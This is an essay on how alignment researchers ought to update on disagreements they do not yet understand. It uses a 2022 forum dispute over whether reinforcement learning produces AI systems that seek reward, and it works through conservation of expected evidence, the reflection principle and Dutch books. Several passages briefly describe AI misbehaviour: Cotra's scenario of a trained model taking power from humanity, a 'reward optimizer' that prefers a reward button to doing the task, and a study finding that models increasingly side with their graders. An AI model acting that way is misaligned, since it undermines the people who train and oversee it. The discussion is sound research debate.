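# How alignment researchers should weigh disagreement they do not yet understand

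## A dispute about reward, and the question it raises

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They disagree about basic matters, including what goals an AI system acquires in training, and they often learn of a disagreement before they understand it. When a capable colleague rejects a researcher's view, she may not hear the reasons until later, or may be unable to follow them. How far should she change her mind before she understands the reasons? Epistemologists who study disagreement have approached this problem by asking how much weight a person should give to the contrary opinion of someone equally able. Other philosophers have used probability theory to ask how the beliefs a person expects to hold later should affect what she believes now.

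### The exchange of 2022

In 2022 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected to several recent accounts of the danger from AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a system receives a number, the reward, for its behaviour, and training adjusts the system to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Ngo thought the accounts concentrated too much on systems that learn to want high reward. He made the objection in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a page of quick notes on the forum LessWrong, and began the note by warning that he had written it quickly and not very carefully.

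He named two targets. The first was Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, from July of that year, which describes an imaginary model, Alex, that a company trains by human feedback on a wide range of tasks. Cotra argued that such a model would more likely than not take power from humanity if companies race ahead, the training method keeps working at scale, and safety efforts stop at the obvious measures. She thought a takeover likely whether Alex acted to secure its rewards or from some other motive. The second target was a paper by Michael Cohen and colleagues. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen summarised the paper as deriving everyone's death from six assumptions about an advanced agent that plans over the long term in an unknown environment.

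Ngo expected reward to be a hard goal for an AI system to learn, because it is abstract and remote from what the system observes. He also doubted that a system that did learn it would seek power. He gave no number. He worried most about a system that cares somewhat about reward but seeks power for the sake of more concrete goals.

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied that these points were arguments against certainty that AI will grab power to get reward, but much weaker arguments against a probability of 50%. Later in the thread he called it "a very natural hypothesis with 50-50 chances" that training will produce a system that cares about how people evaluate its work, not only about doing it. Cotra also commented, putting the chance that a system comes to care about "some version of reward" at about 50%, for roughly Christiano's reasons.

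Alex Turner, who had written a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, disagreed with them most. Earlier that year, he had argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) that reward will probably be at most a secondary and fairly weak motive in the systems it trains. On Ngo's page, he emphasized the comparison with people, who learn partly by reinforcement but care about much besides reward.

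All four wrote at length and openly admitted how much they did not understand. Christiano said he did not understand Ngo's analogy with humans and could not tell whether Ngo had a specific reason for his view or whether their intuitions simply differed. Cotra did not understand why reward "isn't something the model has direct access to". Turner explained his reasoning to Christiano in four steps and said it seemed straightforward, but added that there were probably "pieces of your perspective I'm just not seeing".

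After several rounds, Ngo reread the thread and decided that he and Christiano had been "arguing at cross purposes in some ways". He had meant to dispute a narrower claim, that a system comes to want reward for its own sake and that this desire leads it to pursue power over the long term, beyond the current training episode. He found it plausible that a system might seek high reward as a means to some other goal, or that it might want high reward within a single episode.

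The stated credences alone make Cotra and Christiano look closer to each other than they were, and Ngo further from both. Cotra's 50% is about what a system cares about, whereas Christiano's central argument, by his own account, does not require the system to think about reward at all. He argues that developers select a system for getting reward across very many tasks, so the safest prediction is that it will also get reward in new situations. Ngo accepted as plausible a good part of what "caring about some version of reward" could cover.

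### Reward, policy and training objective

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, illustrates the method with a recycling robot. At each step the robot checks whether its battery is high or low, then searches for a can, waits for someone to bring one, or goes home to recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery dies during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot. The reward is the number of cans collected, with a penalty for each rescue.

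The robot's policy is the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does. Before training, the rule might be to pick among the three actions at random whatever the battery reads. Suppose that the robot searches on a low battery, goes flat, and receives a reward of −3. The training process then makes searching a little less probable when the battery is low. On another occasion the robot recharges first, which earns nothing, and then searches and finds two cans. Recharging should get some of the credit for those cans, and to give it that credit the training process works with a sum of rewards over time in which later rewards count for less:

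r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, recharging and then finding two cans is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, compared with −3 for the flat battery. The training objective is the expected value of this sum, and training adjusts the policy to raise it. (In other kinds of training, the objective is a loss, which training adjusts the policy to lower.) After enough rounds, the robot learns a sensible policy, such as searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low.

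The same scheme covers language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the prompt replaces the battery reading and the model's response replaces the action. The policy is the probability of each response given the prompt. The reward is a score for the response, typically from a second model that developers have fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses.

The robot's policy receives the battery level as input, while the reward goes to the training process. Textbooks tend to pass over this distinction. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), for example, introduces the reward signal as something that "defines the goal of the agent", a description Turner rejects. He argues that reward changes the policy by strengthening whatever led to the reward, which leaves open what the trained policy aims at, if anything. We could describe the trained robot as following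 a rule about batteries, trying to collect cans, or trying to make the reward number large. As long as collecting cans is the only way to raise that number, all three descriptions predict the same behaviour.

If someone installs a button that raises the reward number, a can-collecting robot can get reward without collecting any cans. Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that gets a lot of reward and, in cases like this one, reliably chooses the reward over the completed task when it can have only one. Nobody would suspect a robot with two battery readings of such a preference, but the question becomes serious for systems that can understand how people train them.

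### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability from 0 to 1. Odds express the same thing as a ratio of the credence for the claim to the credence against it, so that a credence of 0.5 is odds of 1:1 and a credence of 0.8 is odds of 4:1. To update is to change one's credence in response to evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

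new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the credence and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

Turner and Christiano's argument about reward provides an example. The claim is that reinforcement learning usually produces agents that care about reward. The observation is that humans, who learn partly by reinforcement, care about many things in the world besides reward. Suppose a researcher starts with a credence of 0.5 in the claim, or odds of 1:1. Turner estimated that the observation would have a probability of about 0.2 if the claim were true. He gave no figure for its probability if the claim were false, so let it be 1, the value most favourable to his case. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2, the new odds are 1:5, and the researcher's credence falls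 to 1/6, or about 0.17.

Christiano thought that evolution would have favoured creatures that care about the outside world however reinforcement learning usually turns out, so the observation barely distinguishes the two possibilities. He estimated that it moved his odds by less than 10%. From the same starting point, that gives odds no worse than about 1:1.1, or a credence of roughly 0.48. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Christiano had also allowed for the many differences between brains and neural networks, while Turner's 0.2 includes no such adjustment. But much of the gap between 0.17 and 0.48 comes from how the two men reasoned about a fact neither doubted.

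Elsewhere on his page, Ngo describes a person's credences as lossy summaries of the different opinions her underlying models would produce. A credence of 0.5 may come from one model in which the considerations balance, or from a standoff between two models that contradict each other, and a new argument could reasonably affect those two states of mind differently. Still, applying Bayes' rule requires a number, as does saying exactly how far to move.

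### Three ways of not understanding

A researcher who says she does not understand her colleague may be in any of three situations, and she has different evidence in each.

A researcher may know only a colleague's verdict. Someone who read only the opening sentence of Ngo's note would know that he disagreed with Cotra, but not why. Her only evidence would be that a person with his abilities and record disagreed.

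She may have heard the argument but be unable to write out its premises and steps in a form the colleague would accept. Christiano was in roughly this position over the analogy with humans. He summarized what Ngo seemed to him to be saying, and replied in part that human learning is not just reinforcement learning. Turner answered that nobody in the conversation believed it was, and that the summary looked to him like a strawman. Besides the colleague's conclusion, a listener in this position knows what the argument is about and what sort of consideration it relies on, and she may be able to test parts of it.

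Or she may be able to restate the whole argument and still not see why it convinces anyone. Cotra came close to this with Ngo's claim that reward is an unnatural goal. She identified the intuition she thought the claim mostly depended on, and said she did not really share it. A researcher in her place sees a gap in the argument where her colleague sees none. The colleague may have noticed something she missed or may have made a mistake, and examining the gap again will not necessarily tell her which.

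A researcher has grasped an argument when she is no longer in any of these three situations. She can restate it in a way her colleague agrees with, and she can see why it persuades someone who holds it. She can do both and still conclude that the argument should not persuade her colleague. She can also be wrong about whether she has grasped it, as Ngo and Christiano seem to have been for several long, detailed replies before Ngo noticed that they were discussing different claims.

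### Conceptual disputes, and the question in exact form

A dispute is conceptual when it is mainly about reasoning, definitions or framing, and both sides may have the same data. By contrast, if two researchers disagree about whether a model cheats on its coding tests, and only one of them has read the logs, sharing the logs will probably settle the matter. Sharing data would have done little to settle the 2022 dispute. Turner cited findings by the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and colleagues that certain dopamine signals mirror an error signal from reinforcement learning. Christiano did not dispute the findings, but he called them "incredibly weak evidence" for Turner's conclusion.

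Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "access". When Cotra said that a model seems to have direct access to its reward, another participant asked when it was supposed to have this access, since the reward for an action usually comes only after the model has chosen it. A yes or no to Cotra's original question would not have helped much until someone defined the term.

Few disputes are purely conceptual, and there is now some data on this one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the tendency of language models to side with whatever grades them trends upward over reinforcement learning. In 2022, though, the participants were mostly missing pieces of each other's reasoning. A researcher who has not seen the logs can at least list what they might show and work out how each result would change her view, but if she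 has not understood an argument, she may be unable to say what she would learn by understanding it.

Suppose an alignment researcher has a credence of 0.7 that AI systems trained on reward will come to pursue reward. She then learns that a capable colleague has a credence of 0.2. She may understand the colleague's argument within days, in a year, or never. Once she understands it, she can judge it on its merits, but what should her credence be until then?

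## What your expected future credence says about your present one

A researcher waiting to hear a colleague's argument usually has some idea of how likely it is to persuade her. This expectation limits what she can coherently believe now. By a theorem called conservation of expected evidence, her present credence must equal the average of the credences she might have after hearing the argument, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

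Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, named the theorem in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). He illustrated it with the priest Friedrich Spee's 1631 account of witch-hunters, who treated both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt, on the grounds that witches pretend to be good. If a virtuous life raises the probability of guilt, a wicked one must lower it.

### The derivation and what it assumes

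Let H be the disputed claim, and let E₁ to Eₙ be the observations the researcher might make, of which she will make exactly one. If H is true, it is true together with one of these observations, so the separate cases add up to H:

P(H) = P(H and E₁) + … + P(H and Eₙ)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E₁) equals the probability of E₁ multiplied by P(H | E₁), the probability of H given E₁. Replacing every term in this way gives the law of total probability:

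P(H) = P(E₁) × P(H | E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) × P(H | Eₙ)

A researcher who updates by conditioning adopts P(H | E₁) as her new credence if she observes E₁, and likewise for the others. Call these possible new credences c₁ to cₙ. Then

P(H) = P(E₁) × c₁ + … + P(Eₙ) × cₙ

and the right-hand side is her average future credence.

The derivation assumes that her credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability, that she will update by conditioning, and that she knows beforehand everything she might observe. *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2023) argues that this last assumption is unrealistic for most forecasting. By the second morning, a weather forecaster has learned whether it rained on the first day, but he has also received reports from stations around the globe, and he could not have listed all their possible contents in advance. The paper also cites two older complaints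 about conditioning. Ian Hacking objected in 1967 that it ignores the effort of thinking, and David Lewis granted that people should sometimes revise their beliefs in response to conceptual discoveries. Both complaints apply to someone about to hear an argument, because she may learn nothing from it except a line of reasoning she could already have followed on her own.

She can still apply the theorem to a coarse description of the outcomes, such as whether the argument will persuade her, as long as she leaves none out. People often do leave one out. In 2019 Abram Demski listed six mistakes that people make with the theorem. One is to think that a test is worthless unless it can return a "no". Demski sometimes checks whether he is dreaming and concludes that he is awake. The check almost never returns "dreaming", because he almost never manages it while asleep, but for the same reason completing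 it is good evidence that he is awake. The alternative to a "yes" can be no answer at all, so a researcher waiting for a colleague's argument should count the possibility that the colleague never sends it.

### A forecast that does not fit

Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.2 that AI systems trained on reward will come to pursue reward. A colleague who thinks it likely has promised to explain why. The researcher sees a 40% chance that the explanation will take her to 0.6, and otherwise expects to stay at 0.2. Her average future credence is

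0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36

so a present credence of 0.2 is incoherent, given her own forecast.

A bettor could exploit the gap between her present credence and the credence she expects to have later. At a credence of 0.2, she regards $20 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. The bettor buys one from her for $20 and offers to sell it back after the explanation. She will pay $60 for it if the argument has persuaded her and $20 if it has not. He cannot lose money, and she sees a 40% chance that he will gain $40. Vovk quotes Lewis's description of this position as "a risk of loss uncompensated by any chance of gain".

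She can repair the inconsistency by moving to 0.36 now. If the argument then fails, her credence falls by 0.16, back to 0.2. A failed argument is therefore evidence against the claim, though she had treated it as no news. If the argument succeeds, her credence rises by 0.24, to 0.6. Weighted by their probabilities, the fall and the rise offset each other, since 0.6 × 0.16 and 0.4 × 0.24 both equal 0.096.

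The researcher moves to 0.36 because she has found that her figures are inconsistent. If she had started at 0.36, expecting the explanation would have given her no reason to move. This advice is consistent with Yudkowsky's point that merely expecting to encounter evidence should not shift a belief.

The repaired figures imply that the argument is more likely to persuade her if the claim is true than if it is false. With a present credence of 0.36, she gives a probability of 0.24 to the claim's being true and the argument's persuading her. The probability that it persuades her is therefore 0.24/0.36, or about 0.67, if the claim is true, and 0.16/0.64, or 0.25, if it is false. If she doubts that her colleague would be so much less persuasive when defending a falsehood, she should reconsider the credence of 0.6 that she expects to have if persuaded. Whether a future credence deserves such trust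 is a separate question.

With these numbers, she can't keep her credence at 0.2 by planning to drop further if the argument fails. The 40% chance of reaching 0.6 contributes 0.24 to the average by itself, so the average would exceed 0.2 even if she planned to fall to zero. If she lowered the chance of persuasion to 25%, that part would contribute 0.15. The other 75% of cases would have to contribute the remaining 0.05, so her credence after a failed argument would be about 0.07.

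### Direction and average

A coherent person can still sometimes predict which way her credence will move. The first mistake on Demski's list is to think she never can, and he answers it with the case of a universal law that somebody already mostly believes.

Suppose a researcher is 95% confident that no system trained by a certain method will ever choose reward over a completed task. She is about to run a test that has a 50% chance of catching an exception if any exist. The probability that she finds one is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and her credence would then drop to zero. In the other 97.5% of cases, it rises to 0.95/0.975, or about 0.974. She can be nearly certain that her credence will rise, but the likely rise is small and the unlikely fall is large. Weighted by probability, each is about 0.024, so they cancel and her expected future credence is still 0.95. If her expected credence were higher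 than that, she would already have reason to raise her present one.

Usually a person should expect to move towards what she already thinks is true. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a good exception, which he credits to Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk. You are in a boat and think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is no waterfall, you will see a "no waterfall" sign at the one-mile mark. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your credence that you will die is therefore 8%, and there is an 80% chance that it will rise to 10% when no sign appears. You can predict that you will probably become more worried about something you think improbable, but only by two percentage points.

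Evidence moves a researcher's credence towards the truth on average, but she does not know where the truth lies, so she cannot expect it to move her in a particular direction on average. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on a Bayesian statistics blog, gives an example with two rival hypotheses that start at 0.5 each. The first hypothesis's expected probability after the data is 0.60 if it is true and must be 0.40 if it is false, so the overall average stays at 0.5. A researcher who is confident in her view can likewise expect a full discussion to support it more often than not, and still expect no change in her credence on average.

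Recent work has used the theorem to test language models. A sequence of quantities is a martingale if the expected next value, given everything known so far, always equals the present value, as it does for coherent credences. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had a second model rate, from 0 to 1, the belief that a language model expressed at the start and end of its reasoning. They then fitted a line relating the change to the starting belief. For a coherent reasoner the slope should be zero, and a positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall. They found that predictable changes were widespread in event forecasting, in contested opinions from a Reddit forum and in predictions of which papers a conference would accept. They informally describe the principle as the unpredictability of direction, which is Demski's first mistake, but their formula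 concerns the average size of the change. They had also tried predicting direction alone, but dropped it because it ignored size and produced "random-seeming results".

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to AI agents and warns that measurement noise can make a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact. When a measured belief happens to be too high, the next measurement will tend to be lower even without new evidence. Credences that people produce on the spot are noisy too. Our researcher's 0.2 might have been 0.3 on another morning, so some of the gap between 0.2 and 0.36 could be noise.

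### How likely a credence is ever to reach a given level

The theorem also limits the probability a researcher can assign to ever reaching some higher credence, however many arguments she hears. Let p be her present credence and q a higher one. Suppose she stops keeping track when her credence first reaches q, or on a fixed date if it has not done so by then. MIT's lecture notes *Martingales, risk neutral probability, and Black-Scholes option pricing* include Joseph Doob's result that a martingale that stays within fixed limits has the same average at the stopping point as at the start, under any stopping rule that does not use information from the future. So her average credence when she stops is p.

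Let r be the probability that she reaches q. In those cases her credence when she stops is at least q, and in all others it is at least zero. Therefore

p ≥ r × q + (1 − r) × 0

and so r ≤ p/q. For the researcher at 0.2, the chance of ever reaching 0.6 is at most 0.2/0.6, or one third. Her forecast of 40% broke this limit, which is why no plan for the other cases could rescue it.

Applying the same reasoning to the credence that the claim is false shows that the chance of ever dropping from p to a lower credence q is at most (1 − p)/(1 − q). The researcher who holds 0.7 while her colleague holds 0.2 can therefore give at most a 0.3/0.8 chance, or 37.5%, to ending up at her colleague's credence. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that she would agree with him once she understood him, 0.7 is too high, because her average future credence would be only 0.6 even if she expected to become certain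 of the claim in the other half of cases.

Similar limits should apply to prices in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay 100 if an event happens. Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, considered an election in which every candidate's price starts below some level b. The expected number of candidates whose price ever reaches b is then 100/b. For the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, the expected number was five at a price of 20 and six at a price of 16.6. The actual numbers were five and nine. Most of the movement was what one should expect in a race with no clear favourite, although commentators had thought that unusually many candidates rose and fell that year.

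Carlsmith applied the limit to himself in a 2023 essay on predictable changes of mind about AI risk. A coherent credence has at most a one-half chance of doubling and at most a one-tenth chance of growing tenfold. In 2021 he published a 5% probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. To be coherent in 2021, he would have had to think such an increase less likely than not. He was unsure whether he had since received enough worrying evidence to justify the change, and thought he might simply have been wrong.

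He could have caught the problem earlier by splitting the estimate up. He had also put a 65% probability on the relevant kind of advanced AI being developed by 2070. Since 0.05/0.65 is about 0.08, his estimates implied that, if such systems arrived, he would on average be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He illustrated the calculation with someone who thinks a future model, GPT-6, is 80% likely to be "scary smart", and who would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Her credence in catastrophe today should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%, however remote the danger feels before the model arrives.

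The limit is most severe for very small credences. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone who holds that credence must give at most a one in 50,000 chance to ever reaching 1%. Thorstad thought the figure too generous, but he also doubted that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense at present. Given that doubt, his estimate may not be a credence he would update by conditioning, which the derivation requires.

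A record of someone's past credences cannot show with certainty that she was incoherent. Vovk proves that any sequence of forecasts could have come from a coherent forecaster who received information from outside the list of expected observations, so long as the forecasts never rule out a possible outcome. The bettor could exploit our researcher only because she had announced in advance how she would react. Some records are still improbable for a coherent person. One reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that such a person should assign a probability of less than half a percent to swinging from 20% to 30% and back ten times.

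*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) sets out a more general check on such swings. On average, a coherent person's squared changes in credence must add up to the reduction in her uncertainty. The uncertainty at a credence c is c × (1 − c), which is 0.16 at a credence of 0.2. Ten full swings, or 20 moves of 0.1, would total 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, which is more than she can coherently expect. A researcher's credence can therefore move a good deal as she hears one side and then the other, but she can't coherently expect it to go back and forth indefinitely.

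Carlsmith also warns against using the limit to hold down a new estimate for the sake of consistency. If a researcher said 0.1% last year and the evidence now seems to her to support 10%, she should say 10%, since last year's number may well have been the mistake.

### When the argument turns out to be bad

Hearing a bad argument for a claim can be a reason to lower your credence in it, even though people offer bad arguments for true claims and false ones alike. Guive Assadi gives an example in *Updating on Bad Arguments* (2024). He imagines having a credence of 0.1 that the last common ancestor of octopus and cuttlefish was intelligent. His friend Richard, who is generally smart and reasonable, thinks that it was. Assadi expects that Richard may well have a good argument, but the evidence Richard cites turns out to be irrelevant. A good argument would have raised Assadi's credence. His possible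 later credences, weighted by their probability, have to average 0.1, so the bad argument must lower his credence below that.

Assadi does not say how far a bad argument would lower his credence, but the amount follows from the theorem once the other figures are fixed. Suppose he saw a 30% chance of a good argument, which would have raised his credence from 0.1 to 0.2. That case contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to his present 0.1. The other 70% of cases must contribute the remaining 0.04, so a bad argument leaves his credence at about 0.057. With a 40% chance of a good argument, a bad one would leave it at about 0.033. The fall equals the rise a good argument would have caused, multiplied by the odds he gave to hearing one. A bad argument from a leading expert on cephalopod evolution should therefore lower his credence more than one from a layman who is known to argue badly.

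The economist Bryan Caplan had argued along the same lines in a 2019 post on Econlib. When a brilliant friend sends him mediocre arguments for a view, he thinks less of the view. Several readers objected. One doubted that the quality of people's arguments for a position has much to do with whether it is true. Another, Peter Gerdes, pointed out that people almost never make the best case they can, especially on social media. These objections concern the likelihood ratio, not the theorem. A bad argument should lower your credence in a claim only if bad arguments are more likely when the claim is false, and on Twitter they may be about equally likely either way.

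Scott Alexander describes the extreme case in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). In fields such as ancient history, he expects false arguments to sound just as convincing to him as true ones, so he doesn't treat a convincing argument as evidence and doesn't change his mind. This is consistent, but it means he cannot count a weak argument against a view either. Caplan can treat his friend's mediocre links as evidence against a view only if better links could have persuaded him of it.

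Demski also lists the opposite errors, in which people discount arguments too heavily. For some time he ignored any argument short of a mathematical proof if it came from someone who had set out to defend a conclusion, because such people select their evidence. He now thinks that this throws evidence away, and that a listener should estimate how convincing a case she would expect from someone who was selecting, then update on the difference between that and the case she hears. He also rejects, less confidently, the related idea that nobody can credibly say something they are under pressure to say. Nor does he think that a person must always discount her own best reasoning because people's best reasoning is generally unreliable. In his view, the theorem applies to the details of her reasoning, and a broad category such as "people who think they are right" leaves out too much of what she knows.

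The last mistake on the list is to assume that a colleague is wrong if she cannot give a reason. Her failure to give one should lower your credence in her claim, but from a level that her making the claim had already raised. A reader of Assadi's post raised the same point about the octopus, asking whether 0.1 was Assadi's credence before or after he learned that Richard disagreed. If it was before, then learning of the disagreement raised his credence above 0.1, and the bad argument lowered it from there.

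Assadi replied that he should have discussed the order, but that he thought his credence should still end below 0.1 if he already knew that some smart people disagreed with him, because he would have learned that at least some of them had worse arguments than he had expected. This is plausible in his example, but it does not follow from the theorem. Suppose learning that Richard disagrees takes him from 0.1 to 0.15, and a good argument would then take him to 0.25. If he gives a good argument a 40% chance, a bad one leaves him at about 0.083, below where he began. If he gives a good argument a 30% chance, a bad one leaves him at about 0.107, slightly above where he began. His final credence also depends on how much Richard's disagreement alone should move him, which depends on how reliable Richard is and how surprising his disagreement was.

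An alignment researcher may find an argument good or bad, but she may also be unable to follow it. Suppose the researcher who moved to 0.36 sees a 30% chance that she will fail to understand the explanation, and thinks this equally likely whether the claim is true or false. In the other 70% of cases, her earlier figures apply. She now has a 28% chance of reaching 0.6, a 42% chance of falling to 0.2 and a 30% chance of staying at 0.36, and the average is still 0.36. If she cannot follow the argument, she should stay at 0.36. Going back to 0.2 would treat an argument she has not understood as one she has understood and rejected. When Christiano could not make out Ngo's analogy with humans, he had less reason to change his credence than if he had understood it and found it weak.

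## When to trust the belief you expect to reach

A researcher who held a credence of 0.2, and saw a 40% chance that her colleague's explanation would raise it to 0.6, moved to 0.36 to make her figures consistent. That move assumes 0.6 would be a reasonable credence after the explanation. If she thinks her colleague can persuade people of things whether or not they are true, she can instead stay at 0.2 and regard the 0.6 as a mistake she is liable to make. Which she should do depends on how far she should trust her own judgment after the conversation.

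### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that she should defer completely. Let P₀ be your credences now and P₁ your credences at some later time. His reflection principle requires, for every claim H and every number r, that

P₀(H | P₁(H) = r) = r

Supposing you will later have credence r in H, your credence in H now should be r. If you don't know what you will later believe, your credence now should equal your expected future credence.

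Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* gives a case that makes the principle attractive. An envelope on your desk contains your blood test results, and you learn that, whatever they are, you will be optimistic about your health after reading them. It would be odd to keep worrying until you opened the envelope.

Van Fraassen's own argument was about betting. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) presents it as a conditional bet, which is called off unless you come to have the credence in question, and a side bet on whether you will. In Hedden's example, you think there is a 50% chance that your credence in H next week will be 0.65, but your current credence in H, conditional on that, is 0.75. A bookmaker offers you two bets today, and a third next week if your credence is then 0.65.

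| | You reach 0.65 and H is true | You reach 0.65 and H is false | You do not reach 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet, today | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
| Side bet, today | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Third bet, next week | −$35 | +$65 | no bet |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet looks fair to you when the bookmaker offers it, and he adds a cent to each one so that you have a reason to accept. You lose about $5 whatever happens. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and van Fraassen concluded that anyone who violates reflection is irrational.

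The reflection principle resembles conservation of expected evidence but is much stronger. The theorem applies to someone who is sure she will update by conditioning on what she learns. Reflection requires everyone to defer to their later selves, whatever happens to them in the meantime. Van Fraassen thought that anyone committed to conditioning was also committed to reflection. *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge* (Weisberg 2007) argues that neither entails the other, and that the connections between them depend on poor assumptions about how well people can introspect.

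### Drink, breakfast and a late train

In all the standard counterexamples to Reflection, something other than learning will change your mind. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, takes one from David Christensen. Bob expects that by midnight he will be drunk and confident that he can drive perfectly well. Reflection would require him to be just as confident now, while he is sober. In another, from William Talbott, Joe had sushi for breakfast this morning and expects to have forgotten it in a year, but that gives him no reason to doubt it today.

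In the third case, you are sober and forget nothing. You are waiting for a train that you think has a 50% chance of coming, and you are sure that if it comes, it will come in exactly one hour. You have no watch. After 55 minutes you will be unsure whether the hour is up, so your credence that the train is coming will have fallen to, say, 40%. You can foresee this drop from the start, but it gives you no reason to lower your credence to 40% now.

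Elga's repair depends on separating a person's judgement from her information. He completely defers to his local weather forecaster, so if her credence in rain is 60%, his is too. He calls someone he treats in this way an expert. But suppose he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain 5%. He still trusts her judgement, so he should believe what she would believe if he told her about the clouds. He then treats her as a guru:

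P(H | the advisor has credences P′) = P′(H | X)

Elga proposes that you treat your future self as a guru, adopting the credence your future self would have if given whatever you know now that they will not. Next year Joe will doubt that he had sushi, but he would be confident of it given the vivid memories he has this morning. The train case needs a further correction because you will lose track of the time. You should match the credence you would have in 55 minutes on the supposition that exactly 55 minutes had passed, which is still 50%.

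A researcher can easily face Joe's problem. If she knows a good objection to her colleague's argument but suspects she will have forgotten it by the time he explains himself, she should ask what she would think if he persuaded her and someone then reminded her of the objection.

None of this helps Bob, whose judgement will be impaired. Elga thinks it is rarely reasonable to defer completely to anyone. If his forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, Elga would conclude that she was crazy, and he would conclude the same about himself if he learned that he was going to believe it.

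### Correcting for expected mistakes

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states exactly when reflection holds. You must be certain that you will update by conditioning and that whatever you come to accept as evidence will be true. The proof also assumes that you know your present credences and that you will receive exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence. Your present credence in H is r conditional on each body of evidence that would leave you with credence r in H, so it must also be r conditional on your receiving one of them.

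Hardly anyone is certain of those things, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else:

P₀(H | P₁(H) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which you expect r to exceed the credence that your evidence will support, judged by your present standards. Briggs tests the formula on another of Christensen's cases, a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If nothing you could learn would make flying likely, D is 0.99 minus your present credence, so learning that you will take the drug doesn't change your credence. If you expect to judge the evidence well, D is close to zero and you should nearly obey reflection.

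The bookmaker can still take Bob's money, because Bob will bet against his midnight self before he starts drinking and happily take the other side at midnight. Briggs distinguishes Dutch books that expose incoherent beliefs from those that expose only self-doubt, meaning the suspicion that one's beliefs are or will become incoherent. The bets against someone who violates reflection expose only self-doubt, which is sensible in a person who expects to be drunk. Hedden goes further and compares the earlier and later selves to the two suspects in a prisoner's dilemma. Each self accepts the bets that look good to it, and neither is irrational, even though together they lose money.

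The principle still has defenders. Van Fraassen (1995) answered the counterexamples without relying on Dutch books, and stated the principle in a form that also covers vague opinions. Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* offers two justifications, the first of which keeps the betting argument under what he calls an "undogmatic reading". But even if a bookmaker could guarantee you a loss, that wouldn't show whether your present or future credence is better, which is what the researcher needs to know.

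Briggs's version can still be demanding. In an example adapted from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She also knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and are right to. Briggs says she should lower her credence now, before the contrary evidence arrives, provided she expects that evidence to be genuine and not misleading. Similarly, someone with an exciting new argument about reward should take into account how such arguments usually turn out, even before anyone has refuted hers.

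### Whether being persuaded tracks the truth

"I would be convinced if she explained it" is therefore a reason to move now only if you are more likely to be convinced of the claim when it is true than when it is false. By Bayes' rule, moving from a credence of 0.2 (odds of 1:4) to 0.6 (odds of 3:2) requires a likelihood ratio of 6. For the researcher to trust the 0.6, her colleague must be six times as likely to persuade her if the claim is true as if it is false. If he is equally likely to persuade her either way, D is 0.4 and she should stay at 0.2, however sure she is that he would persuade her.

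A one-sided advocate usually falls somewhere in between. Suppose he shows her only what helps his case, and so would persuade her 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 1.5, so his success supports a credence of only about 0.27. If she knows how he selects his evidence and will remember to allow for it, she can trust the 0.27 she will reach. If she expects to be persuaded to 0.6, she should subtract the excess over 0.27 beforehand. Either way, the prospect of hearing him gives her no reason to move from 0.2 today.

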